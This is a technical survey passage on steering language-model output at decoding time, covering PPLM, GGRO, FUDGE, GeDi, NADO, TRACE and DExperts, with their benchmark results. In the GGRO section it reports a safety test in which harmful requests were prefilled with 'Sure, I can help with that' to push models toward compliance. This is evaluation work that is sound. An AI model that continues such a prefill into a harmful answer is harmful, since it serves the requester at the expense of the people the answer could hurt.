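| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradients and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topic control, most of the improvement comes from the gradients. Ranking adds little on its own, probably because ten samples generated without the gradients often include none on the right topic. Results varied widely by topic. With gradients and ranking together, 69.4% of the politics passages matched their topic, but only 27.2% of the military ones did.

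The sentiment results are less favourable to the gradients. Ranking plain samples was slightly more accurate than using gradients alone, and the text was much more fluent. Ranking adds more to steered sampling (34 points) than to plain sampling (22 points), and it recovers about two thirds of the fluency lost to steering. In a smaller test on clickbait headlines, gradients alone lowered the success rate from 36.3% to 33.3%, while ranking alone raised it to 48.9% and both together raised it to 60.7%.

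Dathathri and colleagues also reversed the gradient of a toxicity classifier to make text less toxic. On openings designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary openings that named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4% on two, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third. Four volunteers labelled the passages.

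### Comparisons with trained models and weighted decoding

The team also compared full PPLM, with ranking, against other methods in separate pairwise tests. PPLM's sentiment score ranged from 61.1% to 84.4% depending on which method it was compared with, so scores are comparable only within the same test.

PPLM performed about as well as CTRL, the 1.63-billion-parameter model trained with control codes. On the five topics that matched a control code, PPLM scored 56.0% and CTRL 50.0%, with almost equal fluency. On sentiment, CTRL scored 76.7% and PPLM 70.0%, and CTRL was slightly more fluent. The comparison used only one CTRL passage per opening, or 30 for sentiment, so these gaps are too small to show which method is better. Roughly matching CTRL is still a good result for PPLM, which used a frozen model a fifth of CTRL's size and a tiny classifier.

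The sentiment version of weighted decoding applied Bayes' rule directly, multiplying each token's probability by the classifier's score for the text with that token added. It reached 18.9%, about the same as plain GPT-2 in the first experiment, while PPLM reached 61.1%. Weighted decoding probably did poorly because the classifier averages hidden states over the whole text, so one more token barely changes its score.

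PPLM won by its widest margin against a GPT-2 tuned with reinforcement learning to write positive text. People judged 84.4% of PPLM's passages positive, compared with 13.3% of the tuned model's, though the PPLM paper's appendix gives 26.7% for the tuned model. This is a weak test of fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the model to add 24 tokens to book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, but the PPLM comparison gave it openings of a few words, such as "The pizza". Its output had a perplexity of 217, about five times that of plain GPT-2, which suggests that the test was very different from its training conditions.

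Size may also have put the tuned model at a disadvantage. Ziegler and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 774-million-parameter model, but their public code works only with a 124-million-parameter one. Dathathri and colleagues used that code, so they probably tested the smaller model, although their paper lists it as 345 million. In Ziegler and colleagues' own experiments, people preferred the large tuned model's continuations to those of the untuned model in 88% of sentiment comparisons.

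### Short sight, fooled classifiers and cost

PPLM's objective uses the classifier's score for the text through the next token, with no estimate of how the rest of the text will turn out. This error lowered the success rate in the two-token example. PPLM can make corrections at later steps, but by then the prefix may have made the attribute hard to achieve.

Following a gradient can also raise the classifier's score without producing the attribute. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked updates quickly lead to "fooling examples", inputs that a classifier scores highly although they look wrong to people. PPLM is especially prone to this because its classifier reads the same hidden states that the updates change, so the score can rise without a matching change in the text. The KL penalty and the fusion limit this problem but do not prevent it.

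Word lists have a simpler flaw, which is that repeating a listed word satisfies the objective. With the opening "The potato" and the science list, a step size of 0.01 produced a readable passage about research on potatoes, but at 0.05 the text broke down into repetitions of the word "experiment". Stopping the updates after 20 tokens helped. The usable range of step sizes also depends on the opening. Odd combinations such as "The pizza" and space required double or triple the step size, and one resulting passage described a restaurant with "two additional space spaces".

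PPLM needs several forward and backward passes through the full base model for every token. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) timed PPLM on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL with 10 updates per token. It took 3.116 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the plain model. At that rate, a 256-token passage takes 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds, so one steered passage takes as long as 52 plain ones. Ranking ten plain samples matched the gradient updates on sentiment, so ranking might well have done better given equal computing time, but the PPLM experiments did not include that comparison.

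Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, found a way to avoid running PPLM's slow decoding for every new reply. They applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, and measured 148.5 seconds per token on an older graphics card. They then used PPLM's replies to train a set of adapters, small extra layers inside the frozen model, for each attribute. The adapters took 0.123 seconds per token and controlled the text better than PPLM. An external classifier found the attribute in 70.0% of their replies, compared with 49.5% of PPLM's. Human judges also preferred the adapters on the attribute and saw no significant difference in how human the replies sounded. However, the adapters' vocabulary was narrower, and their negative replies often used words such as "horrible" and "worst". For a fixed attribute that many users need, these results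 favour training on PPLM's output over running PPLM live.

### Gradient guidance on current models

Recent methods also optimise hidden states while keeping the weights fixed, but they usually replace the small classifier with a reward model and make fewer changes. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) applies almost the same normalised update as PPLM to a sparse re-encoding of the current hidden state, and only at steps that a gating rule selects. *GradCuit* (2026) inserts a few extra states at one layer and optimises them for each problem.

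*KV-PRM* (2026) changes the same cached keys and values as PPLM, but only when one AI agent passes its work to another. The gradient comes from a reward model that scores reasoning steps. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose by 1.6 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 1.2 points with the 8-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on each of two years of the AIME mathematics contest rose by 3.3 points, or one problem in 30. The paper calls these results preliminary.

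Lin and Zhang (2026) test gradient methods more fully in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. They criticise earlier methods for relying on small classifiers built for one narrow task and for applying updates at every position, which can make long texts unstable. Their main example is SEA, a 2025 method that runs noisy gradient updates on the logits of a whole response. They report that the result is often incoherent and that the base model has to rewrite it. They did not test PPLM, but in their tests SEA's answers to everyday requests scored 7.34 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 8.03 for the unsteered model.

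Their own method, GGRO, leaves the hidden states alone and changes a small number of actual tokens. It monitors the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. The base model writes greedily until the entropy exceeds a threshold, and this point ends a segment. The program then computes the reward model's gradient with respect to the tokens of the draft, which gives a rough estimate of how the reward would change if another token stood at the start of the segment. It puts the most promising token there, and the base model writes the rest again. After up to eight rounds, the reward model scores all the versions, and the program keeps the best and moves on. (The printed formula for choosing the token has a minus sign that would favour tokens expected to lower the reward. This contradicts the stated aim and is probably a slip.)

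This design avoids one of PPLM's weaknesses because it uses the gradient only to propose a token, and the reward model then scores real text instead of altered hidden states. The base model also needs no backward pass.

Lin and Zhang tested GGRO mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, with a reward model of the same size. The hardest test used harmful requests where the response already began with "Sure, I can help with that." The unsteered model gave a harmful answer in 54.0% of cases. Best-of-64, which generates 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, reduced this to 34.3%, and GGRO reduced it to 26.2%. GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 6.0% for the unsteered model and 0.4% for best-of-64. In a single run of 100 requests on Qwen3-8B, GGRO reduced the rate of harmful answers from 25% to 11%, compared with 14% for best-of-64.

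The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. An AI judge comparing the helpfulness of the two methods' responses to 150 prompts preferred GGRO in 45.3% of cases and best-of-64 in 44.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GGRO raised accuracy from 44.1% to 54.0%, but best-of-64 reached 52.5%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful answers fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

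In an ablation, the team removed the gradient and only chose among sampled segments. The rate of harmful answers rose from 26% to 38%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell only from 54.0% to 52.9%, about two questions out of 210. The gradient therefore matters most when the base model rarely produces a good continuation by itself, as in PPLM's topic experiment. The number of interventions also matters. Raising the threshold above the one used for the safety test cut the share of inserted tokens from 9.7% to 6.3% of the text, and the rate of harmful answers again rose to 38%.

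GGRO still scores unfinished text. Reward models are trained on complete responses, so their scores for fragments can be unreliable. Lin and Zhang rely on earlier evidence that segments ending at high-entropy points are self-contained enough to score, but a segment's score still doesn't estimate what the base model will write next.

GGRO was faster than best-of-64 on long answers, taking 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions instead of 1,293. On replies of at most 150 tokens it was slower, taking 252 minutes per 100 prompts instead of 201. At that speed GGRO takes at least one second per token, so even with few interventions it is too slow for live chat on the single graphics card used in these tests.

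## Scoring every candidate token with a classifier: FUDGE and GeDi

Unlike PPLM, FUDGE and GeDi score the candidate tokens. FUDGE limits the computation by running a small classifier on only the most probable tokens. GeDi limits it by using a class-conditional language model, which scores the whole vocabulary in two passes. Both methods need only output probabilities from the base model.

### FUDGE: a classifier for unfinished text

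An ordinary attribute classifier learns from finished texts. Yang and Klein instead train theirs on every prefix of each text and give each prefix the label of the finished text. A formal sentence of 20 tokens becomes 20 training examples, all labelled "formal", even if the first is only the word "I".

With these labels, the classifier's best prediction for a prefix is the share of training texts beginning with it that have the attribute. If 100 texts begin with "I would" and 80 of them are formal, an output of 0.8 gives the lowest error. This share is the future factor of the exact rule, averaged over the training texts. Most long prefixes occur only once, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. A classifier trained only on finished texts has not learned to predict the attribute from a prefix. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which applies FUDGE to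 the difficulty of a chatbot's language, rules out off-the-shelf classifiers for this reason.

At each step, FUDGE takes the base model's 200 most probable next tokens, appends each one to the prefix and runs the classifier on the result. It adds the logarithm of the classifier's output to the token's log-probability, rescales the probabilities to sum to one and samples a token. The classifiers are small recurrent networks, so the extra runs take little compute. FUDGE took at most 15 minutes on one graphics card for each of the paper's test sets, while PPLM needed a few hours for the topic test alone. A user can replace the base model with a larger one without retraining the classifier, provided the two base models split text into the same tokens.

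Training on outcomes lets FUDGE favour words that make the attribute more likely to appear later, even if they don't express it themselves. In one passage steered toward space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Earth" was on the list of space words and "ship" was not, but "ship" made "Earth" more likely to follow.

### Combining predictors

FUDGE handles several attributes by adding the log-probabilities from a separate classifier for each. With two attributes $a$ and $b$, the guidance term is

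$$\log p(a \mid x_{<t}, v) + \log p(b \mid x_{<t}, v)$$

This equals the logarithm of the joint probability only if $a$ and $b$ are independent given the prefix and the candidate token. Suppose a user wants text that is both political and civil. After token A, 50% of continuations are both political and civil, and the rest are neither. After token B, 60% are political and 60% are civil, but only 20% are both. The products are 0.25 for A and 0.36 for B, so FUDGE favours B, although A is more than twice as likely to satisfy both requirements. Rescaling would remove an error that was the same for every candidate, so the harm comes from attributes whose relationship changes with the candidate token.

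Yang and Klein expected metre, rhyme and sentence endings to be roughly independent. They were less confident about topic words, since a text that mentions "planet" is more likely to mention "orbit". Their translation experiment also assumes that the classifier can predict formality without the Spanish source. It reads only the English output, so it has no information about the Spanish still to be translated, which may be full of slang.

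### Couplets, topics and translations

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on GPT-2 Medium, the version used in PPLM's experiments, and on a translation model. In the hardest test, FUDGE was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a separate classifier for each of these three properties on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2. Those texts contained essentially no correct couplets.

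According to a rule-based checker, 44% of FUDGE's lines met all three requirements, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for plain GPT-2 or PPLM. PPLM's classifiers read the base model's last hidden layer and predicted metre and rhyme very poorly, so the layer probably doesn't hold that information in an accessible form. Only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines passed, mainly because the checker rejects loose rhymes and words missing from its dictionary. FUDGE's lines were less fluent than plain GPT-2's, with perplexity rising from 44.3 to 70.9 and the average score from a grammar classifier falling from 0.52 to 0.44.

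A poetry program such as Hafez could do better on this task. It can check metre and rhyme word by word and block every word that breaks the rules, so it can succeed every time. Yang and Klein avoided this method because it isn't available for attributes such as formality.

For topic control, FUDGE reuses PPLM's word lists and openings to generate 80-token passages. Its classifier estimates whether a given word will appear later in the text. Requiring every word on the list would be too strict, so FUDGE multiplies the sum of the words' log-probabilities by $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the length of the list and $\lambda = 4$ stands for the number of words wanted.

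To avoid rewarding passages that only repeat the list, the test counts related words that are not on it. "Success" is the average number of different such words per passage, so a score of 0.59 means about three in five passages. Human judges also compared each of the other methods directly with FUDGE.

| Method | Held-out topic words per passage | Judged on topic (FUDGE in same test) | Fluency, 1–5 (FUDGE in same test) | Dist-2 |
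|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.22 | 16% (78%) | 4.11 (4.30) | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 24% (76%) | 3.95 (4.22) | 0.70 |
| Fixed bonus for listed words | 0.14 | 49% (75%) | 2.50 (4.21) | 0.42 |
| PPLM, without ranking | 0.48 | 45% (74%) | 4.05 (4.16) | 0.78 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | – | – | 0.75 |

FUDGE's lead over PPLM in held-out words is modest (p = 0.04), but human judges clearly preferred FUDGE. The fixed bonus again shows how badly perplexity can mislead. Its repetitive text had a perplexity of 33.8 under the original GPT model, lower than plain GPT-2's 37.1, but an average of 7,802 under Transformer-XL.

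FUDGE has no guidance weight, but $\lambda$ plays much the same role here. Raising it from 4 to 8 increased success from 0.59 to 0.76 and perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5. Changing the limit of 200 candidates had less effect, with success at 0.54 for 100 candidates and 0.61 for 400.

The third task was to translate casual Spanish conversations into more formal English. The main metric was BLEU, which here measured overlap with reference translations rewritten to be fluent. FUDGE raised BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96 and the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51. With a translation model fine-tuned on similar conversations, FUDGE barely changed BLEU (22.03 to 22.18) and raised formality from 0.41 to 0.48. Many of the edits only corrected capitals or punctuation. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations in a formal style reached a formality score of 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.87 because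 the rewriting often lost the meaning.

### Was the fine-tuned baseline fair?

The fine-tuned model in the topic test often repeated the listed words. Yang and Klein suggest that its training data caused this. To keep the model close to its original distribution, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own samples, which they also used to train FUDGE's classifiers. Generated text is more repetitive than human writing, and training on it may make the model even more repetitive. FUDGE uses the samples only to train its classifiers, so the base model's probabilities don't change.

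The data may be only part of the explanation. In the couplet test, another GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same kind of samples produced text as varied as plain GPT-2's (both had a Dist-2 of 0.74), though ten syllables leave little room for repetition. The prompting probably contributed. The fine-tuned topic model had learned to write text that would later include one given word. At test time, the program computed the model's logits once for each listed word and averaged them, which Yang and Klein call an ad hoc method. If the program kept prompting the model with words that had already appeared, the effect would resemble the fixed bonus.

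The baseline was fair in that both methods learned from the same data, but it was a weak test of fine-tuning in general, because a developer would normally train on human writing about the topic or on the model's best samples. In the couplet test, a single fine-tuned model had to learn a combination that its training data almost never contained, while FUDGE could learn the three properties separately. The results therefore show that combining predictors helps when examples of the full combination are missing, but they are much weaker evidence about fine-tuning with good examples.

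### GeDi: the whole vocabulary in two passes

FUDGE's cost grows with the number of candidates, which rules out a large classifier. GeDi avoids this limit with a class-conditional language model, which outputs a probability for every next token in a single pass. Krause and colleagues run it twice on the same prefix, once with a label for the wanted class $c$ and once with a label for the opposite class $\bar c$. If both classes are equally common in training, Bayes' theorem turns the two lists of token probabilities into a classification of every candidate:

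$$p(c \mid x_{<t}, v) = \frac{P(x_{<t} \mid c)\, P(v \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(x_{<t} \mid c)\, P(v \mid x_{<t}, c) + P(x_{<t} \mid \bar c)\, P(v \mid x_{<t}, \bar c)}$$

The program already has the two prefix probabilities, since they are the products of the token probabilities from earlier steps. Each new step therefore takes only two passes, plus some arithmetic for each candidate token. An ordinary classifier of the same size would need one pass per candidate, or about 25,000 times as much computation for a vocabulary of 50,000.

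The paper's toy example uses the prefix "The party was" and a model trained on film reviews. If the prefix is equally likely in both classes, its probabilities cancel.

| Next token | Probability, positive label | Probability, negative label | Probability of positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| cinematic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

On its own, the positive model would generate "cinematic" more than twice as often as "amazing" because it was trained on film reviews. Comparing it with the negative model removes this bias. "Cinematic" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so it provides no evidence about sentiment and gets a neutral score of 0.5. The base model, which isn't specialized for films, then determines how likely the word is in a passage about a party.

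### Length normalisation, weight and filter

The formula worked poorly for long texts. Evidence from each token accumulates, and eventually the classifier gives nearly every candidate a probability close to 0 or 1. Suppose the prefix is already 1,000 times as likely under the positive label. "Amazing" then scores 0.9999 and "awful" 0.991, so the guidance barely distinguishes them. Krause and colleagues found that the probabilities were poorly calibrated, so the two words could score almost the same even when the text was not certain to end up positive.

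GeDi replaces the probability of the whole text under each label with its $t$-th root, where $t$ is the length of the text in tokens, so in effect it classifies by the average evidence per token. It then raises the resulting probability of the desired label to a power $\omega$, the guidance weight, and multiplies it by the base model's probability for the candidate token. The experiments used $\omega = 30$ for sentiment and 150 for topics.

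These weights look enormous beside the exact rule's weight of 1, but the root offsets much of their effect. When the evidence so far is balanced and the text is long, the logarithm of the guidance factor is approximately

$$\frac{\omega}{2t} \log \frac{P(v \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(v \mid x_{<t}, \bar c)}$$

plus a constant that rescaling removes. With $\omega = 30$, the multiplier in front of the logarithm is 1 at token 15 and 0.1 at token 150. In the toy example, "amazing" is the fourth token, and guidance multiplies its probability relative to "cinematic" by about 1,200. If the same choice came at the hundredth token, the factor would be only 1.4. GeDi's guidance is therefore very strong at the start of a text and fades as the text gets longer.

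GeDi also filters the tokens. It ranks them by their probability of belonging to the desired class and keeps the smallest group from the top of the list whose steered probabilities add up to at least $1 - \rho$. For sentiment, $\rho$ was 0.7, so the group must hold at least 30% of the steered probability. If "amazing" ranks first and has a steered probability of 35%, the filter removes every other token. Unlike nucleus sampling, this filter can remove the base model's most probable tokens. In the 2020 preprint, Krause and colleagues also kept any token whose class probability exceeded a set threshold, since there was no need to remove words that were already acceptable.

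An ablation in the 2021 version compared the weight and the filter at similar perplexity. For sentiment, an automatic classifier found the intended tone in 95% of texts with the filter alone, 86% with the weight alone and 96% with both. For toxicity, the weight mattered more. The share of toxic texts was 24% with the filter alone, 13% with the weight alone and 8% with both.

### What GeDi achieved

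Krause and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium as the class-conditional model and used it to guide GPT-2 XL. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, about 1.6 times as long as without guidance but less than a thirtieth of PPLM's time. The extra time per token does not depend on the size of the base model, so guidance slows larger models by a smaller proportion.

The sentiment test used 50 openings of book chapters, although the class-conditional model had learned sentiment from film reviews. The automatic classifier assigned the requested sentiment to 96–100% of GeDi's texts, depending on the sentiment and decoding method, and to 62–78% of PPLM's. Human judges saw a smaller advantage for GeDi. With greedy decoding toward positive text, they rated its positivity 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for PPLM and 3.16 for the unguided model. GeDi had a clear lead in their ratings for negative text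 and for sampled text.

The same test confirmed that the effect of the training domain largely cancels out. Annotators thought 61% of continuations resembled film reviews when the class-conditional model generated them, but fewer than 5% did when it only guided GPT-2 XL.

GeDi can also steer toward topics absent from its training data. Krause and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a topic name matched a text, using the labels "true" and "false", so a user could supply any topic word. With sports left out of training, guidance raised the share of sports texts from 6% to 62%. For world news, the share rose only from 22% to 30%. The preprint added a loss that directly rewarded correct classification to ordinary language-model training, which improved topic accuracy from 61% to 74%, but the published experiments used only the ordinary loss.

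The toxicity experiments used 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows how often the Perspective API classified a continuation as toxic. In the sampling test, an opening counted as a failure if any of its ten continuations was toxic.

| Method | Toxic openings, greedy | Other openings, greedy | Toxic openings, worst of 10 | Other openings, worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 79% | 5% | 98% | 25% |
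| PPLM | 71% | 2% | 94% | 15% |
| GeDi | 67% | 1% | 89% | 4% |

GeDi nearly eliminated toxic continuations of ordinary openings. After toxic openings, it still produced toxic text two thirds of the time under greedy decoding, and the average toxicity score fell only from 0.67 to 0.61. The improvement was larger on 100 openings chosen because they looked harmless but often led to toxic text. Human judges found 60% of the unguided model's greedy continuations toxic, compared with 27% for GeDi and 28% for PPLM. GeDi also worked on GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, where the share of toxic continuations fell from 57% to 21%. Because only 100 token probabilities were available per step, the team tripled the guidance weight to 90.

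### Predicting the outcome or judging the text so far

FUDGE trains its classifier on labels for complete texts, while GeDi appears to classify only the words written so far plus one candidate. In theory, both estimate the share of training texts with a given beginning that belong to the wanted class, provided GeDi is used without length normalisation. This is because an ideal class-conditional model gives a prefix the probability that a text of that class starts that way, whatever comes later. For example, many positive reviews begin with "I expected to hate this film", so the positive model would give this opening a high probability despite the word "hate". Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, likewise treat both methods as approximations of one expected attribute probability.

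Length normalisation removes this forecast. Suppose 99 neutral tokens precede one that makes the negative class 1,000 times as likely. The exact formula gives the positive class a probability of 0.1%, but taking the hundredth root of the likelihoods raises it to 48%. GeDi's score therefore describes the average tone of the text so far, which suits attributes such as sentiment and toxicity that show up throughout a text. It would work poorly for rhyme, which depends on one word at the end.

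Neither paper tested the other's method. The closest comparison is GeDi's ablation, which replaced the class-conditional model with a small recurrent classifier. Sentiment accuracy fell from 96% to 73%, and the share of toxic texts rose from 8% to 18%. This suggests that a small network gives weaker control. However, the GeDi paper does not mention training that classifier on prefixes, as FUDGE does, so the ablation is not a test of FUDGE.

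### Learning from the base model's own text

Both methods learn from a labelled dataset how a prefix is likely to turn out, but the exact rule depends on how it is likely to turn out when the base model continues it. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduces NADO to address this mismatch. NADO generates texts with the base model, labels each finished text with a rule or an existing classifier, and trains a network to predict that label from every prefix. The network outputs a value for every possible next token at once, so it needs only one pass per step.

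FUDGE had already trained its couplet and topic classifiers on GPT-2's own samples, so NADO's criticism applies mainly to FUDGE's formality classifier, which was trained on an outside collection of English sentences.

NADO adds a training term that encourages each prefix's value to match the average value one token later, the kind of consistency Rohatgi and colleagues analysed. Meng and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a factor $\delta$ of the true value, the KL divergence between the target and the steered distribution is below $(2L+2)\ln\delta$ for a text of $L$ tokens. If the estimates are also consistent, the bound drops to $2\ln\delta$. For errors of up to 10% and a text of 100 tokens, the bounds are 19.3 and 0.19 nats. Training can only encourage consistency, so a real network falls somewhere between the two cases.

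NADO scored 20.8 to 21.0 BLEU on FUDGE's translation task without fine-tuning, compared with FUDGE's 17.96, and 0.52 to 0.54 for formality, compared with 0.51. Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the base model's distribution. But NADO also had access to 10,000 Spanish sentences from the task's training set and used the Spanish source as an input, while FUDGE's classifier received only English. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed. NADO also tended to remove fillers such as "uh", which would bring its output closer to the cleaned-up references.

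In another test, a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large had to write a sentence containing a given set of concepts. NADO raised the share of concepts included from 87.0% to 97.1% and also improved BLEU. The method is harder to use when the base model almost never succeeds, because the samples contain hardly any positive examples. Meng and colleagues tested this with a base model that was not given the required concepts and included only 8.5% of them. They first trained the guide on successful texts, then used it to generate better samples and corrected for the changed sampling probabilities, and coverage reached 96.1%.

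Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DiNADO*, identify further weaknesses: rare attributes produce very small gradients, the method depends heavily on the consistency term, and a few extra transformer layers have limited capacity. Their version separates the overall level of the values at each step from the differences between tokens, which also lets the method be combined with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. LoRA gives the guide more capacity but brings the method closer to the training that decoding-time control was meant to avoid.

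### Replacing the learned forecast with a calculation

Weng and colleagues argue that a prefix classifier has to do two difficult things at once: predict how the text will continue and judge the result. Their method, TRACE, separates these tasks. It first trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the base model. This much simpler model moves between a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. Because the future depends only on the current state, TRACE can calculate averages over all possible continuations without generating any.

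The attribute classifier also has to be simple. It gives each token $x_i$ a weight $w(x_i)$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together. For non-toxicity, an insult would get a low weight and most other words a weight near 1. Writing $z$ for the hidden state, the future factor is

$$p(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \prod_{i \le t} w(x_i) \sum_z p(z \mid x_{\le t})\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i > t} w(x_i) \,\Big|\, z\Big]$$

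The program calculates the expectations once, working backward from the end of the text, and reuses them for every prompt. Suppose no word so far carries a penalty, and a candidate leads to a calm state with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.2. If texts stay clean with probability 0.9 from the calm state and 0.4 from the hostile one, the candidate's factor is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

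This calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model but only approximate for the base model. The product of weights also ignores word order, so a threat gets the same score as a harmless sentence made of the same words. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that real attributes don't fully fit this form, but they report less toxic output than FUDGE, GeDi and several training methods, with about 10% more time per token. The toxicity tests used GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B, a small model from 2024. A new attribute needs only a new set of token weights, and fitting them took about three seconds for each of 76 real or fictional personalities. TRACE combines attributes by multiplying their factors, which requires the same independence assumption as FUDGE.

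Other successors keep the learned classifier. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes CriticControl, which trains its predictor by reinforcement learning, and MIL-Decoding, which computes toxicity scores for individual tokens. Air-Decoding also keeps GeDi's comparison and, according to *LaPA$^2$* (2025), uses attribute-specific control prefixes to obtain the class-conditional probabilities. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) applies FUDGE's approach to a model that proposes chemical reactants token by token, where the classifier has to predict a property of the whole reaction from an unfinished string.

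## Contrasting two tuned models: DExperts and its successors

DExperts compares wanted text with unwanted text, as GeDi does, but it skips the step of turning the comparison into a class probability. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on wanted text (the expert) and another on unwanted text (the anti-expert). Both models read the same prefix as the base model. The program then adds the difference between the expert's logits $z^+$ and the anti-expert's logits $z^-$ to the base model's logits $z$:

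$$\tilde P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the guidance weight. In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies the base model's probability for each token by $(P^+/P^-)^\alpha$ and rescales.

### Three tokens, with and without the expert

The paper's example is the prefix "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word could be "her", which leads toward violence, or "his", which might lead to a coat. Neither word is offensive, so a word list would miss the difference, but a model fine-tuned on toxic comments gives "her" the higher probability. Suppose there are only three candidates:

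| Next token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | α = 1 | α = 2 | Anti-expert only, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 50% | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 21.7% | 7.0% | 28.4% |
| his | 30% | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 52.2% | 67.6% | 55.2% |
| the | 20% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 26.1% | 25.4% | 16.4% |

The ratio has no upper limit, so DExperts truncates the base model's distribution before applying the guidance. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of one in 10,000 under both the base model and the expert, and one in a million under the anti-expert. Such tiny probabilities are mostly noise, but the ratio of expert to anti-expert is 100. With $\alpha = 2$, the token's weight grows 10,000-fold, and it would take 36% of the probability from the three words in the table.

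In the last column, the base model replaces the expert, so the logits become $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$. The contrast is weaker because the two models differ in more than toxicity. Liu and colleagues had trained the expert on non-toxic comments and the anti-expert on toxic comments from the same collection, so subtracting one model from the other cancelled the general style of online comments. The base model was trained on ordinary web pages, so part of the new difference is between web pages and comments. The formula also raises the base probabilities to the power $1+\alpha$, which favours tokens that were already likely.

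In the toxicity test, the anti-expert alone still beat GeDi, but its perplexity was 52.0, compared with 32.4 for the full method, and its text was less varied. For sentiment, steering away from negative text was a poor substitute for steering toward positive text. After openings that always led GPT-2 to negative continuations, only 4% of the anti-expert's continuations were positive, compared with 36% for the full method, although the full method also used a higher guidance weight.

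### The same token under GeDi

In the table above, the ratio for "his" is four times the ratio for "her", so DExperts with $\alpha = 1$ always multiplies the odds of "his" against "her" by four. GeDi, as Krause and colleagues designed it, combines the ratio with the evidence from the whole prefix and multiplies the base probability by the resulting class probability, which cannot exceed 1. Without length normalisation and with a weight of 1, its effect depends on how the text has gone so far:

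| Odds of the wanted class before this token | GeDi factor for "his" | GeDi factor for "her" | "His" relative to "her", GeDi | "His" relative to "her", DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9980 | 1.0015 | 4 |

GeDi stops steering once the outcome is almost certain. This would be correct, and DExperts would overshoot, if the class probabilities were accurate, but GeDi's were poorly calibrated. With length normalisation and balanced evidence, GeDi behaves roughly like DExperts with $\alpha = \omega/2t$, where $\omega$ is GeDi's guidance weight and $t$ is the length of the text so far. Its guidance therefore weakens as the text gets longer, while DExperts keeps the same strength.

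Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that combining the models' probabilities directly steers text more effectively than using them to estimate a class. GeDi's sentiment model was trained on a different set of film reviews, which could have affected the comparison. But retraining it on the DExperts reviews made it slightly worse, so the training data probably doesn't explain the gap.

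### Small experts and little data

The experts can be much smaller than the model they steer. With GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the base model, experts of 124 million parameters reduced toxicity slightly more than experts of 774 million, but the steered text had a higher perplexity (38.2 versus 32.4). Generating a 20-token continuation took 0.19 seconds with the small experts and 0.33 with the large ones, compared with 0.09 for the base model alone.

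They also need little data. The full toxic dataset had about 160,000 comments, but Liu and colleagues got a large effect from 40,960 tokens, or about 650 comments, for each of the two models. Fine-tuning on this amount took about three minutes on one graphics card and lowered toxicity to about GeDi's level. More data reduced it further. A website with its own definition of abuse could build an anti-expert from a few hundred examples.

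Liu and colleagues used the same GPT-2 experts to steer GPT-3 Ada, with only 100 tokens available at each step. The share of openings that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, about the same as for GPT-2. The experts therefore don't have to be copies of the base model, and the 100 tokens included enough non-toxic alternatives.

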